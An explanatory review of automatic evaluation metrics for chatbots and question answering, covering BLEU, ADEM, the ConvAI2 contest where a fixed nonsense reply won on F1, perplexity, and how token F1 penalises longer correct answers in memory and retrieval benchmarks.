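None of this helps much with the paper's main example. One friend asks another what to do tonight, and the other suggests a movie. In the reference, the first friend answers, "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot answers, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" This is a good reply, but it shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0. Counting synonyms as matches would not help, and even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would give it a low score, because the reference turns the movie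 down and the chatbot's reply accepts it.

### The experiment

Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five candidate replies. One was a random line from elsewhere in the data, two came from systems that retrieve existing replies, one came from a neural network that writes new ones, and one came from a person. This gave 100 replies per dataset, which varied widely in quality.

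Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers excluded two volunteers who agreed poorly with the rest (a Cohen's kappa below 0.2). The median kappa was about 0.55. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric and the human ratings of single replies.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
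| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the Ubuntu correlations is statistically significant. The researchers suspect that good answers to Ubuntu questions depend on specific technical terms, which their models seldom produced.

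The last row comes from splitting the raters at random into two groups and comparing their average ratings. This sets a somewhat unfairly high target for a metric, because averaging over eleven or twelve people removes much of the noise in individual opinions, and a single rater would do worse. But it shows that the raters had a stable shared opinion for a metric to predict, so unreliable ratings can't explain the low correlations.

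BLEU-4's correlation of 0.34 with human ratings on Twitter is also weaker evidence for the metric than it seems. Only four replies scored above one billionth. The correlation came from the smoothing constant, which gave shorter matches a tiny weight, so BLEU-4 was in effect a noisy BLEU-2. Much of BLEU-2's correlation came from punctuation and common words such as "the", and it fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when the researchers removed them. BLEU-1 scores also averaged 0.17 for replies close in length to the reference and 0.10 for the rest, while people rated the two groups almost equally (2.66 and 2.57).

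The embedding metrics also made mistakes. In one Twitter conversation, somebody says they have never felt so sad, and a friend offers to listen. The candidate reply "i'm just so happy for you" got high embedding scores, but people rated it poorly. The researchers attribute the high scores to the frequent word "i" and to the closeness of "happy" to "welcome", a word in the reference.

### Why the metrics still separated the models

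On Ubuntu conversations, the embedding average had a correlation of −0.14 with human ratings, even though it gave some models very different scores. Liu and colleagues had computed embedding scores for five models on larger test sets before asking for ratings. On Ubuntu, a neural retrieval model scored 0.650 and the better of two simple keyword-based models scored 0.571, with a margin of error of 0.003. The two models that write their own replies scored 0.580 and 0.130. Without the human ratings, these differences would have suggested that the metric separated good models from bad.

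The small margin of error means only that the researchers measured the average score precisely. With enough replies, any consistent difference between two models becomes statistically significant, including a difference in length, vocabulary or topic. Liu and colleagues think these metrics mostly measure whether a reply shares the reference's topic. They concluded that researchers should check a metric against human ratings for a new task before using it to evaluate that task.

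This doesn't show that the metrics ranked the models wrongly, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the models' average scores with their average ratings.

### How far the result holds

The sample had only 100 replies, so a measured correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value from about 0.17 to 0.52. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests because each conversation supplied five of the replies. A true correlation of 0.2 on Ubuntu is also possible.

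A flaw in the data had made BLEU look better than it was. Each message began with a marker that identified the speaker, left over from preparing the text for a neural network, and BLEU had been matching word pairs that included these markers. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, removed the markers and recalculated the correlations. BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.07, BLEU-4 from 0.34 to 0.14 and ROUGE from 0.12 to −0.08, and none of the corrected correlations was significant. The team also collected ratings for 4,104 new Twitter replies, on which BLEU-2's correlation was 0.04 and ROUGE's was 0.06. The much-quoted 0.36 is mostly an artefact, and the corrected figures support the 2016 paper's conclusion more strongly than the original ones did.

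Word-overlap metrics have done better on other data. Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, report response-level correlations with human judgement of 0.30 for BLEU-4, 0.32 for METEOR and 0.33 for ROUGE-L on 40,000 Twitter replies. They suggest that word overlap works better when the systems are weak, because it can at least detect replies full of irrelevant words. But when they ranked the 11 systems that produced these replies by average score, the correlations with the human ranking were only 0.05, 0.08 and 0.22. In a smaller comparison of five sources of replies to conversations about interesting facts, all three metrics reached 0.90. Averaging therefore sometimes brings a word-overlap metric closer to human judgement, but a developer can't know in advance whether it will.

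Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to work better in constrained tasks, where another component has already decided what to say and the system only has to put it into words. There are fewer ways to say that a restaurant is cheap and Italian than to answer a suggestion about a movie. They called for an experiment to check this. Two later studies come close to that experiment. Novikova and colleagues tested restaurant and hotel sentences, and Takanobu and colleagues tested booking systems. Neither study gives the idea much support. Constrained wording may help BLEU somewhat, but developers still need human evaluation.

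### Several references per conversation

One remedy is to collect more references. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues did this for DailyDialog, a set of written conversations about everyday life, in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019). Crowdworkers wrote four more replies at each of 6,740 points in the conversations, about 27,000 in all. Other workers judged 92% of a sample of the new replies to be appropriate, compared with 95% of the original references.

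The researchers then compared each system reply with whichever of the five references it matched best. On 500 rated replies, all 11 metrics correlated better with the ratings. BLEU-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.21, ROUGE-L from 0.07 to 0.22 and METEOR from 0.11 to 0.22. Vector extrema had the highest correlation, 0.28, up from 0.19. That is still weak, and the method required five references for each point in a conversation.

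An earlier method, *deltaBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015), compared a system's reply with bad replies as well as good ones. The researchers searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for replies to similar messages and collected up to 15 for each message in the test. Five crowdworkers rated how well each one fitted its new conversation, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights from −1 to +1. A system's score rose when it shared words with a good reply and fell when it shared words with a bad one, such as a remark about the weather in Russia in answer to "yeah I can imagine".

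To test the metric, they compared systems two at a time on groups of 100 replies and checked whether the difference in score correlated with the difference in human ratings. The correlation was 0.26 for ordinary BLEU with one reference, 0.32 with all the retrieved references and 0.48 with the weights. Researchers could reuse the weights for each new system, but collecting them took more than 150,000 individual ratings, and a new test set would need new ratings. Liu and colleagues thought such annotation was often infeasible.

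### ADEM, a metric that learned from ratings

Liu and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human ratings, but worried that this might be as hard as training a model to converse. In that case, researchers would have to keep paying people to rate responses and treat automatic scores as rough approximations.

Lowe and colleagues tried it the next year with ADEM, short for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model. They used their 4,104 rated replies, which came from two retrieval systems, a neural text generator and people. A neural network first turned the conversation, the reference and the candidate reply into lists of numbers (vectors) c, r and r̂. The score was

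score = (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α) / β

The first term measures how well the reply fits the conversation, and the second how well it fits the reference. Training adjusted the matrices M and N to bring the scores as close as possible to the human ratings. The constants α and β set the initial scores between 1 and 5.

ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings on 616 replies to conversations it had not seen in training, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2 and 0.10 for ROUGE. ADEM also ranked the four sources of replies almost as people did, though four sources are too few to prove much. A version that did not use the reference reply had a correlation of 0.37, so most of the improvement did not depend on having a reference.

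But developers need a metric for systems that don't exist yet. In the test closest to that use, the researchers trained ADEM four times, leaving out one source of replies each time, and tested it on the replies from the missing source. The correlation averaged only 0.15, and for one retrieval system it was 0.03. Some drop is to be expected, because replies from one source vary less in quality than replies from all four, but these results were still poor.

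In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) then tested whether ADEM would score bad replies as highly as good ones. They used Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. ADEM's mean score for these was 2.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.34. Reversing the word order of every reply left the mean at 2.75, and the reversed version outscored the original 49% of the time. Repeating the conversation back as the reply raised the mean to 3.03. The stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" outscored the real one in 87% of cases. In a 2018 chatbot contest, a fixed nonsense reply had already achieved the best F1.

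The researchers attribute the clustering of scores near the average to the metric's formula. Once the conversation and the reference are fixed, the score is a linear function of the reply's vector, and they argue that this design crowds the vectors together and makes replies hard to tell apart. Lowe and colleagues had also noticed the clustering, and gave the simpler explanation that training penalised large errors heavily, so predicting a score near the average was safest. Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser (2017), in *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems*, also point to a bias towards generic replies.

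A metric could fail these tests and still be useful for ordinary output, because real chatbots don't write their sentences backwards. But ADEM would be dangerous as a training target, since a system could learn to produce whatever it overrates. Sai and colleagues searched 470,000 tweets for the highest-scoring reply to each message, which raised ADEM's mean score to 3.93. People gave an average rating of 1.9 to a sample of 250 replies that ADEM had scored highest.

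Lowe later listed the paper's faults on ML Retrospectives, a site where researchers reconsider their own work. The most serious was that the team had tried ADEM on the ratings from the 2016 experiment, found no correlation, even on Twitter, and did not report it. Lowe attributed the poor generalisation to the small dataset and to underpaid crowdworkers, who had kept their replies as short as they could. ADEM therefore learned to score short replies higher, and attempts to correct this probably didn't fully succeed. When a student tested it on 84 handmade replies, short relevant ones and short irrelevant ones both averaged 3.5. Lowe knew of nobody who had used ADEM to evaluate a dialogue system, although the paper had won an award.

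### The comparisons of 2021 and 2022

Most later metrics were trained without human ratings. Their developers typically took a language model such as BERT, an early model that Google had trained on books and Wikipedia, and taught it to distinguish the real next line of a conversation from a random one. The model's confidence that a reply was real then served as the score, so no reference reply was needed. But random lines are easy to reject. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) complained that no public dataset offered several good and several bad replies to the same conversation. They built one that included irrelevant replies designed to look plausible, and trained a metric called DEB on it.

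By 2021 there were many of these metrics, each tested on different data, so nobody could say which was best. Yeh and colleagues ran 23 metrics on 10 datasets. The table gives response-level Spearman correlations for five of the metrics. USR's developers collected the ratings in the first column, and GRADE's developers collected those in the second.

| Metric | Chats about interesting facts (TopicalChat) | Getting-to-know-you chats (ConvAI2) | Twitter |
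|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

On the ConvAI2 data, where more capable systems had written the replies, word overlap was nearly useless and the new metrics were clearly better. But most metrics did best on the data their developers had used. GRADE's correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.12 on Twitter, where METEOR, a metric from 2005, did far better. HolisticEval's correlation was 0.76 on its developers' ratings and −0.12 on TopicalChat. ADEM's correlation was close to zero or negative on five of the six datasets where the researchers could test it, all of them made up of ordinary system output. DEB had the highest correlations on two of the harder datasets, but these were only 0.36 and 0.40.

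Whole conversations were even harder to evaluate. On 2,200 conversations between people and chatbots, the best metric, FlowScore, had a correlation of 0.14 with the ratings. It still ranked the chatbots much as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, so it could have helped to choose between chatbots but not to find the conversations that had gone badly. On a smaller set of conversations, its correlation was zero.

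Yeh and colleagues also averaged all the metrics. This worked surprisingly well on some datasets (0.56 on ConvAI2) and badly on others (0.15 on one version of DailyDialog). In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict human ratings from all the metrics available up to a given date, then moved the date forward to see how much each new metric added. Across nine datasets from dialogue, summarisation, translation and image description, the newer metrics improved the predictions little, and the Kendall correlation with human ratings rarely exceeded 0.4.

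The reason they give is that the metrics largely duplicate one another. Two automatic metrics disagreed about which of two systems was better 20% of the time on average, while an automatic metric and a human rating disagreed 35% of the time. Human ratings of supposedly separate qualities, such as readability and content, disagreed on only 16% of pairs. Reporting BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR together, as many papers did, therefore provides less evidence than three independent measures would.

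The "glass ceiling" is less firmly established for dialogue than for text generation in general. Only two of the nine datasets were conversations, and the paper's list of metrics includes BLEU, ROUGE and newer embedding-based scores but not USR or GRADE. Kendall correlations also tend to be lower than Spearman correlations on the same data, so 0.4 here indicates closer agreement than 0.4 in the table above. Even so, dialogue specialists were also dissatisfied with their metrics. Mehri and colleagues judged in 2022 that the new ones covered few qualities, generalised poorly and did not correlate strongly with human judgements. In a competition for new dialogue metrics, the nine teams' entries also did worse on the test data than on the development data.

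These metrics are now mostly of historical interest. From 2023, researchers turned to model judges, which can work without a reference response or a training set of ratings. Yang and colleagues found that BLEU was still commonly used, and it has outlasted most of the metrics designed to replace it.

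## The 2018 ConvAI2 contest, where a fixed nonsense reply had the best F1

Liu and colleagues tested their metrics on stored replies. Two years later, the Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2), a competition at the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, gave automatic scores a harder test. People held whole conversations with the systems that had scored best.

The task was small talk between two strangers getting to know each other. Each speaker received a persona of a few sentences, such as "I like to ski" or "I have four children". *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, by Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), reports that 23 teams entered. The organisers scored the entries with three automatic metrics (perplexity, Hits@1 and token F1) on 6,634 human replies from conversations that no team had seen.

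Seven teams reached the final and one dropped out. Paid crowdworkers held 100 conversations of four to six turns with each of the six remaining systems and rated their enjoyment of each chat from 1 to 4. The winner of this round received the grand prize, $20,000 to spend on collecting more data. The winner on the automatic metrics received $5,000 in computing credit.

### Perplexity and Hits@1

Token F1 scores a reply that the system has written. The other two metrics don't require the system to write anything.

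Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts what a person actually said. The evaluator gives the model the conversation so far, then reveals the human reply one word at a time and notes the probability that the model had assigned to each word. For a reply of m words,

Perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × Σ log p(wᵢ))

where p(wᵢ) is the probability of the i-th word. This is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If the model gave the two words of a reply probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1. Systems that only retrieve stored replies have no perplexity, because they don't assign probabilities to words.

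For Hits@1, the system gets a conversation and 20 candidate replies, made up of the real next line and 19 random lines from elsewhere in the data. The score is the percentage of cases in which the system ranks the real line first, so guessing would earn 5%. Choosing a random line counts as an error even if it fits the conversation. In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016), Lowe, Serban and colleagues gave people the same kind of test with five candidates. Crowdworkers found the real reply 74% of the time in Twitter conversations. In Ubuntu support chats, crowdworkers who knew little about Ubuntu found it 53% of the time, and volunteers with Ubuntu experience 84%.

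Systems can also do well on Hits@1 by matching words. When the ConvAI2 organisers added the other speaker's last message to the list of candidates, most systems' scores fell. Repeating someone's message back to them is almost never a good reply, but it shares many words with the conversation.

### How nonsense got the best F1

During the automatic round, the organisers picked several frequent words from the training data and strung them together as "i am you to do and your is like". When this was given as the reply to every message, it scored an F1 of 19.6 out of 100 on the hidden test set. The best real system, from the company Hugging Face, scored 19.5. On a separate validation set, the fixed reply scored 20.5 and Hugging Face's system scored 19.1.

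Token F1 ignores word order, so a jumble of words loses nothing by not being a sentence. The formula simplifies to

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the reference)

and only the number of matches and the two lengths matter. When people talk about themselves, most replies contain "i", "you", "to" or "is", so a reply made of such words usually matches something. These invented references show the effect:

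| Reference | Words shared with the fixed reply | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| i have two dogs | i | 0.15 |
| that sounds fun, i love to cook | i, to | 0.25 |
| what is your favorite food | is, your | 0.29 |
| nice, how old are they | none | 0 |

The sensible answer "yes, a pair of puppies" would score 0 against the first reference, less than the nonsense.

A real chatbot has to talk about something, and it may mention painting where the person in the test data mentioned cooking. The word "painting" then matches nothing and makes the reply longer. Adding a word raises the expected F1 only if its chance of a match is more than about half the current F1, which is roughly 10% at an F1 of 0.196. Common words such as "to" and "your" can have a higher chance than that in this kind of conversation, but "painting" almost never will.

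A system can therefore gain F1 by favouring common words, whatever the other person has said. All the entries with an F1 score were between 7.3 and 19.5, below a fixed reply that ignores the conversation, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one chatbot is better than another.

### People preferred another system

The table ranks the finalists by the crowdworkers' ratings, with one of the organisers' baseline systems and a human partner for comparison. A dash means there was no score.

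| System | Perplexity | Hits@1 | F1 | Enjoyment (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1 | 17.8 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.3 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.9 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.0 | – | 16.0 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.4 | 1.60 |
| Organisers' retrieval baseline | – | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.44 |
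| Human | – | – | – | 3.48 |

Hugging Face had the best score on all three automatic metrics. People enjoyed talking to Lost in Conversation more, even though it had picked out the real reply less than a quarter as often as Hugging Face. ADAPT Centre came second on F1 but last in the human ratings. The baseline had the lowest F1 in the table, but people rated it as highly as the third-placed finalist.

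Five finalists had an F1 score. From highest F1 to lowest, they were Hugging Face, ADAPT Centre, Lost in Conversation, Mohd Shadab Alam and Happy Minions. In the same order, their ranks among the five in the human evaluation were 2, 5, 1, 3 and 4. The squared differences between the two sets of ranks are 1, 9, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 16, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 16) / (5 × 24) = 0.20.

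This correlation is almost worthless as an estimate of how well F1 works. Ranking five systems at random would give a correlation of 0.20 or more about 39% of the time, and without ADAPT Centre the correlation would be 0.80. The finalists were also selected for doing well on at least one metric, which excludes the weak systems that are easiest to identify with a metric. Dinan and colleagues thought they had too little data to study the correlations in depth. The contest is better evidence that a metric can pick the wrong winner than of how often this happens.

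Even the human result is less clear than 3.11 against 2.68 suggests. Lost in Conversation led in all the comparisons described here, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the protocol. Dinan and colleagues report that the contest difference was statistically significant, and two organisers who re-rated a sample of the conversations without knowing which system was which also preferred Lost in Conversation. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) showed new crowdworkers pairs of the contest's conversations and asked which speaker they would rather talk to. They chose Lost in Conversation only 54% of the time. That rose to 81% when each system had talked to itself, because Hugging Face's system quickly broke down without a human partner. *You Impress Me* (2020) had crowdworkers rate the two systems on a four-point scale, and the scores were almost level, at 2.02 and 1.96.

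After each chat, the crowdworkers also had to tell their partner's persona from a random one. They succeeded 98% of the time with Hugging Face, 96% with human partners and 90% with Lost in Conversation. The organisers noticed that systems often copied persona sentences almost word for word, which makes the persona easy to identify but the conversation dull. A high score on this task therefore did not show that the crowdworkers had enjoyed the chat.

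### Faults that only show over a conversation

To find out why Hugging Face had lost, Dinan and colleagues first compared the length of replies, the use of rare words and the amount of repetition. None of these explained it, and by most of their counts Lost in Conversation repeated itself slightly more. But a common complaint in the comments from the blind re-rating was that Hugging Face's system asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it had opened a reply with a question word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, compared with 12 times for humans.

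A metric that scores one reply at a time can't detect this. "What do you do for fun?" is reasonable at almost any point in a first conversation, and the fifth question in a row gets as much credit as the first. The test data also hide the problem, because the system always continues a conversation between two people, so its own earlier questions never appear.

The same applies to contradictions and forgetfulness. One system said it was a snowboard instructor and later that it worked for a food company. Another asked what its partner did for a living after the partner had mentioned working on computers, and got the answer "I just told you silly". Each of these lines could pass as a good reply by itself.

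The organisers called their explanation tentative, and a larger experiment suggests it is incomplete. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tested chatbots on the same task and varied how often they asked questions. People found a chatbot most engaging when 65.7% of its replies contained a question, compared with 28.8% in the human conversations. Even when 99.5% of replies contained one, only 11.9% of crowdworkers said it asked too many. Hugging Face's chatbot may therefore have suffered less from asking too many questions than from asking ones poorly connected to what the other person had just said, a problem the organisers also mention.

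The experiment does support the organisers' broader point about whole conversations. Reducing repetition improved every quality See and colleagues asked about, and repetition between replies was the worst kind. When they controlled both repetition and question-asking, a fairly simple model matched the contest winner's raw engagement score of 3.1, even though the winner was trained on about twelve times as much data.

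### The volunteer ratings

The organisers had also invited volunteers to chat with the systems on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. They planned to combine the volunteers' ratings with those of the paid workers to decide the grand prize, according to the contest page, ConvAI's *SCAI workshop @ EMNLP 2020*. They later discarded all the volunteers' ratings.

Many of the conversations were senseless or offensive, or ignored the instructions, and the organisers had no systematic way to separate them from the good ones. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5, while a coherent chat about dogs and hockey got 4. Volunteers are closer to a chatbot's real users than paid workers are, but their ratings are no more valid than the F1 of a nonsense reply if they aren't trying to have a conversation.

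### The case for keeping automatic metrics

Dinan and colleagues still defended automatic metrics. Developers need something to optimise when they train a system without human partners, and training on any of the three metrics will improve an untrained system. They doubted only that the metrics could separate systems of similar quality. They also said that choosing the finalists without the metrics would have been very difficult.

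The filtering had mixed results. The three best entries on each metric reached the final. Lost in Conversation, the eventual winner, qualified only because it was third on F1, the metric on which a fixed nonsense reply could score best. It had no perplexity score and was eighth of the 12 entries with a Hits@1 score. Using several metrics protected the organisers from the faults of any one of them. But three finalists did worse in the human evaluation than the organisers' baseline, and nobody knows whether any of the 16 eliminated systems would have done better.

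At the earlier rough estimate of a dollar per rated conversation, 100 conversations with each of the 23 entries would have cost about $2,300, which is small next to the grand prize. Automatic scoring saved more during development, when teams could submit a new version every month and test as many versions as they liked on their own computers.

### Perplexity after the contest

Of the three metrics, perplexity has the strongest support from later research. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) compared many versions of Meena, a Google chatbot trained on social media conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with each version and marked whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. A version's score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Perplexity explained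 93% of the variance in these scores, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.96. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, scored 72%, compared with 86% for people.

This surprised the researchers, given the poor record of metrics such as BLEU. But they were comparing similar models, which shared training data, a vocabulary and a method of choosing a reply. Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into words or parts of words, so Meena's 10.2 can't be compared directly with Hugging Face's 16.3.

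Perplexity also doesn't measure how a system turns its probabilities into a reply. When the team searched for Meena's most probable answers to "Why do you like the ocean?", they got variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love it." Sampling answers at random from the same model and choosing the most probable one produced much better results. Further changes to the sampling raised the score from human judges from 72% to 74%, and a rule against repeating earlier turns raised it to 79%. These changes closed half of the gap between Meena and people, although the trained model, and therefore its perplexity, stayed the same. Before that rule, about a third of the conversations contained such repetition, a kind of fault that the ConvAI2 metrics had also missed.

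*Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov, Miller and colleagues, 2018) found something similar on the ConvAI2 task. It used one trained model, with a perplexity of 24.84, and changed only how the model searched for a reply. People scored the model 2.30 out of 4 with the simplest search and 2.70 with a wider one, after correction for harsh and lenient raters. The difference could be partly chance, since each search was tested in about 50 conversations and each score had a margin of roughly 0.25. But perplexity could not have reflected a difference of any size, because it doesn't depend on the search.

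The Meena team also found that fixed replies can beat a neural chatbot when people rate whether replies are sensible. Their program answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT. None of the program's replies counted as specific, whereas 39% of DialoGPT's did, so DialoGPT had the higher average of the two scores, 51% to 35%.

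## Question answering and chat memory: how F1 penalises longer correct answers

Token F1 failed in the ConvAI2 contest partly because small talk has no right answer. Researchers have long used it, along with exact match, to score replies to factual questions, which usually do have one. Both metrics became standard with SQuAD, a 2016 collection of questions whose answers are short phrases copied from Wikipedia articles. Systems trained on SQuAD also learned to copy phrases, so a low score usually meant a wrong answer. F1 also gave partial credit when a system copied an extra word, so "President Lincoln" scored 0.67 if the reference answer was "Lincoln".

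Assistants such as ChatGPT tend to answer in sentences. The table scores several replies against the reference "Sweden", counting every word.

| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The country is Sweden | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| It is not Sweden | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Sweden, Norway or Denmark | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Sweden, which uses the euro | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 |
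| Norway | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second reply is as correct as the first but scores the same as a denial and a guess. If a reply of n words contains a one-word reference answer once, its F1 is 2/(n + 1), so a correct 19-word reply scores 0.10.

### Three prompts, three scores

The problem is serious in tests of chat memory. LoCoMo, a widely used test, consists of ten long conversations, each between two speakers. On average, a conversation has 27 sessions and 588 turns, and comes with 199 questions about what the speakers said. Some questions need a fact from one session, while others require combining facts from several sessions, working out dates or adding general knowledge. Researchers use LoCoMo to compare memory systems, which store information from earlier chats and retrieve it when a language model needs it.

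Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, gave GPT-4o-mini the conversations directly, without a memory system, and changed only the prompt that told it how to answer. The average F1 was 18.7 out of 100 with the prompt from a paper on SimpleMem, a memory system, 36.1 with the prompt from the LoCoMo paper, and 52.9 with a prompt that asked for terse answers.

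Differences between memory systems are much smaller than this 34-point range. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in the LLM Era*, ran 12 systems on LoCoMo with the same language model, and all but one scored between 27.5 and 42.9. They note that the systems' official programs use different answering prompts. If a published comparison gives each system its own prompt, a lead of 10 F1 points may come from one sentence in the prompt rather than from better memory. The ranking could still be right, but readers can't tell from the F1 scores.

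Chen and colleagues attribute the whole range to answer length. Length probably explains most of it, but they report only F1 for the three prompts, so some of the difference could come from the model answering more questions correctly with one prompt than another.

### How people rated the longer answers

The clearest human evidence comes from an older paper, *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023). It tested GPT-3.5, Llama-2, Alpaca and Flan-T5 on three sets of questions: Google searches, questions that require two Wikipedia articles, and questions asked during a conversation. The models received Wikipedia passages with each question. The researchers selected 100 questions from each set for which one of these passages contained the answer, which gave 1,200 answers from the four models.

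Four graduate students in language processing rated the answers. Two of them marked each answer as correct or incorrect after seeing the question and the reference, and a third rating settled disagreements. The first two raters agreed on 92% of answers, with a Fleiss' kappa (which allows for more than two raters) of 0.76. The raters accepted 961 answers and rejected 239.

| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Average for correct answers | Average for incorrect answers |
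|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Token F1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Token recall | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Exact match missed 78% of the correct answers. F1 was 0.3 or lower for 448 of them, nearly half, and in 61% of those cases the model's answer was more elaborate than the reference. Another 11% were answers to open-ended questions such as "what was the watergate scandal?", for which no single reference could cover all the good answers.

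Recall did best among the word-based metrics because it ignores extra words, and most of the correct answers contained every word of the reference. Its correlation was almost as high as that of GPT-3.5 as a judge (0.61) and well above that of BERTScore (0.32), which uses the language model BERT to compare meanings.

The choice between F1 and recall can reverse a ranking. On the Google questions, Llama-2 had an F1 of 9.8, compared with 53.9 for FiD, a much smaller model trained specifically on such questions. But Llama-2 had the higher recall, at 59.3 to FiD's 54.5. FiD had learned to write answers in the style of the references, which raised its F1. The students didn't rate FiD's answers, so there is no direct evidence that people would prefer Llama-2's.

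### What recall misses

Every reply in the first table that mentions Sweden has a recall of 1, including the denial, the list of three countries and the false statement about the euro. Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge the problem with negation but think it matters little in practice, because models seldom answer a question by denying something. That seems reasonable for ordinary output. Lists are a bigger worry, since an uncertain model may well name several candidates, and a system trained to maximise recall would learn to do so every time. F1 penalises the extra words, but a fixed nonsense reply still got the best F1 in the ConvAI2 contest.

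To catch unsupported additions, the researchers propose a second score, K-precision, the share of the reply's words that occur in the source passage. They had the same students judge whether the passage fully supported each of 544 answers. K-precision correlated at 0.50 with these judgements, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for GPT-3.5. It is a decent, cheap check, but it needs a source passage and can miss small changes. For example, a passage gave a dragonfly's average cruising speed as 9.9 miles per hour, and GPT-3.5 wrote "about 10-15 miles per hour". Nearly all the words in such a reply can match the passage even though the fact is wrong. A system could also get a perfect K-precision by copying the whole passage.

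### When better answers get lower scores

Answer length depends on more than the prompt. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up documents and a language model answers from them. They asked four models about invented events, so the models couldn't already know the answers, and supplied up to five documents. These were copies or paraphrases of one document in some tests, and different documents that all supported the answer, such as a news story and a blog post, in others.

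A model judge compared each of 171,228 answers with the reference. The models answered correctly more often with five different documents than with one, by 11 to 24 percentage points depending on the model. Yet even when the documents were all different, exact match and F1 drifted down as the number of documents grew, because the answers became longer. A team that looked only at F1 would have concluded that the extra documents did slight harm. The prompt had told the models to give the shortest correct answer, so asking for brevity doesn't guarantee answers of equal length.

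Token recall closely followed the judge's scores, but this is only limited support for recall, because the judge's instructions made it behave much like recall. It was instructed to accept an answer that included the reference along with other information or in a short list and, when in doubt, to accept any answer in which the reference appeared. The two measures would therefore tend to agree even where both were too generous. Ross and colleagues validated their metrics against one another, without human ratings, so the study is strong evidence that length lowers F1 but weaker evidence that the judge was right.

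The judge accepted every answer that matched the reference exactly, but it also accepted answers that didn't, and these made up 32% of all answers. In the 2023 study, only one of the 239 answers that people rejected was an exact match. An exact match is therefore very good evidence that a short factual answer is correct, but the lack of one is little evidence that the answer is wrong.

### The case for F1

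F1 takes very little compute, gives the same result each time and doesn't depend on the biases of a model judge, though each of these advantages is smaller than it sounds.

The saving mattered more in 2023, when Adlakha and colleagues considered GPT-4 too expensive for large-scale evaluation. GPT-5.2 cost a tenth of a cent per label in the TikTok study. At that rate, judging one system's answers to all of LoCoMo's nearly 2,000 questions would cost about $2. LoCoMo answers may be longer than TikTok comments, but even several times that amount would be small next to the cost of most research projects. F1 still makes sense for scoring millions of answers during training, but a system trained this way may learn to shorten its answers whether or not users want that.

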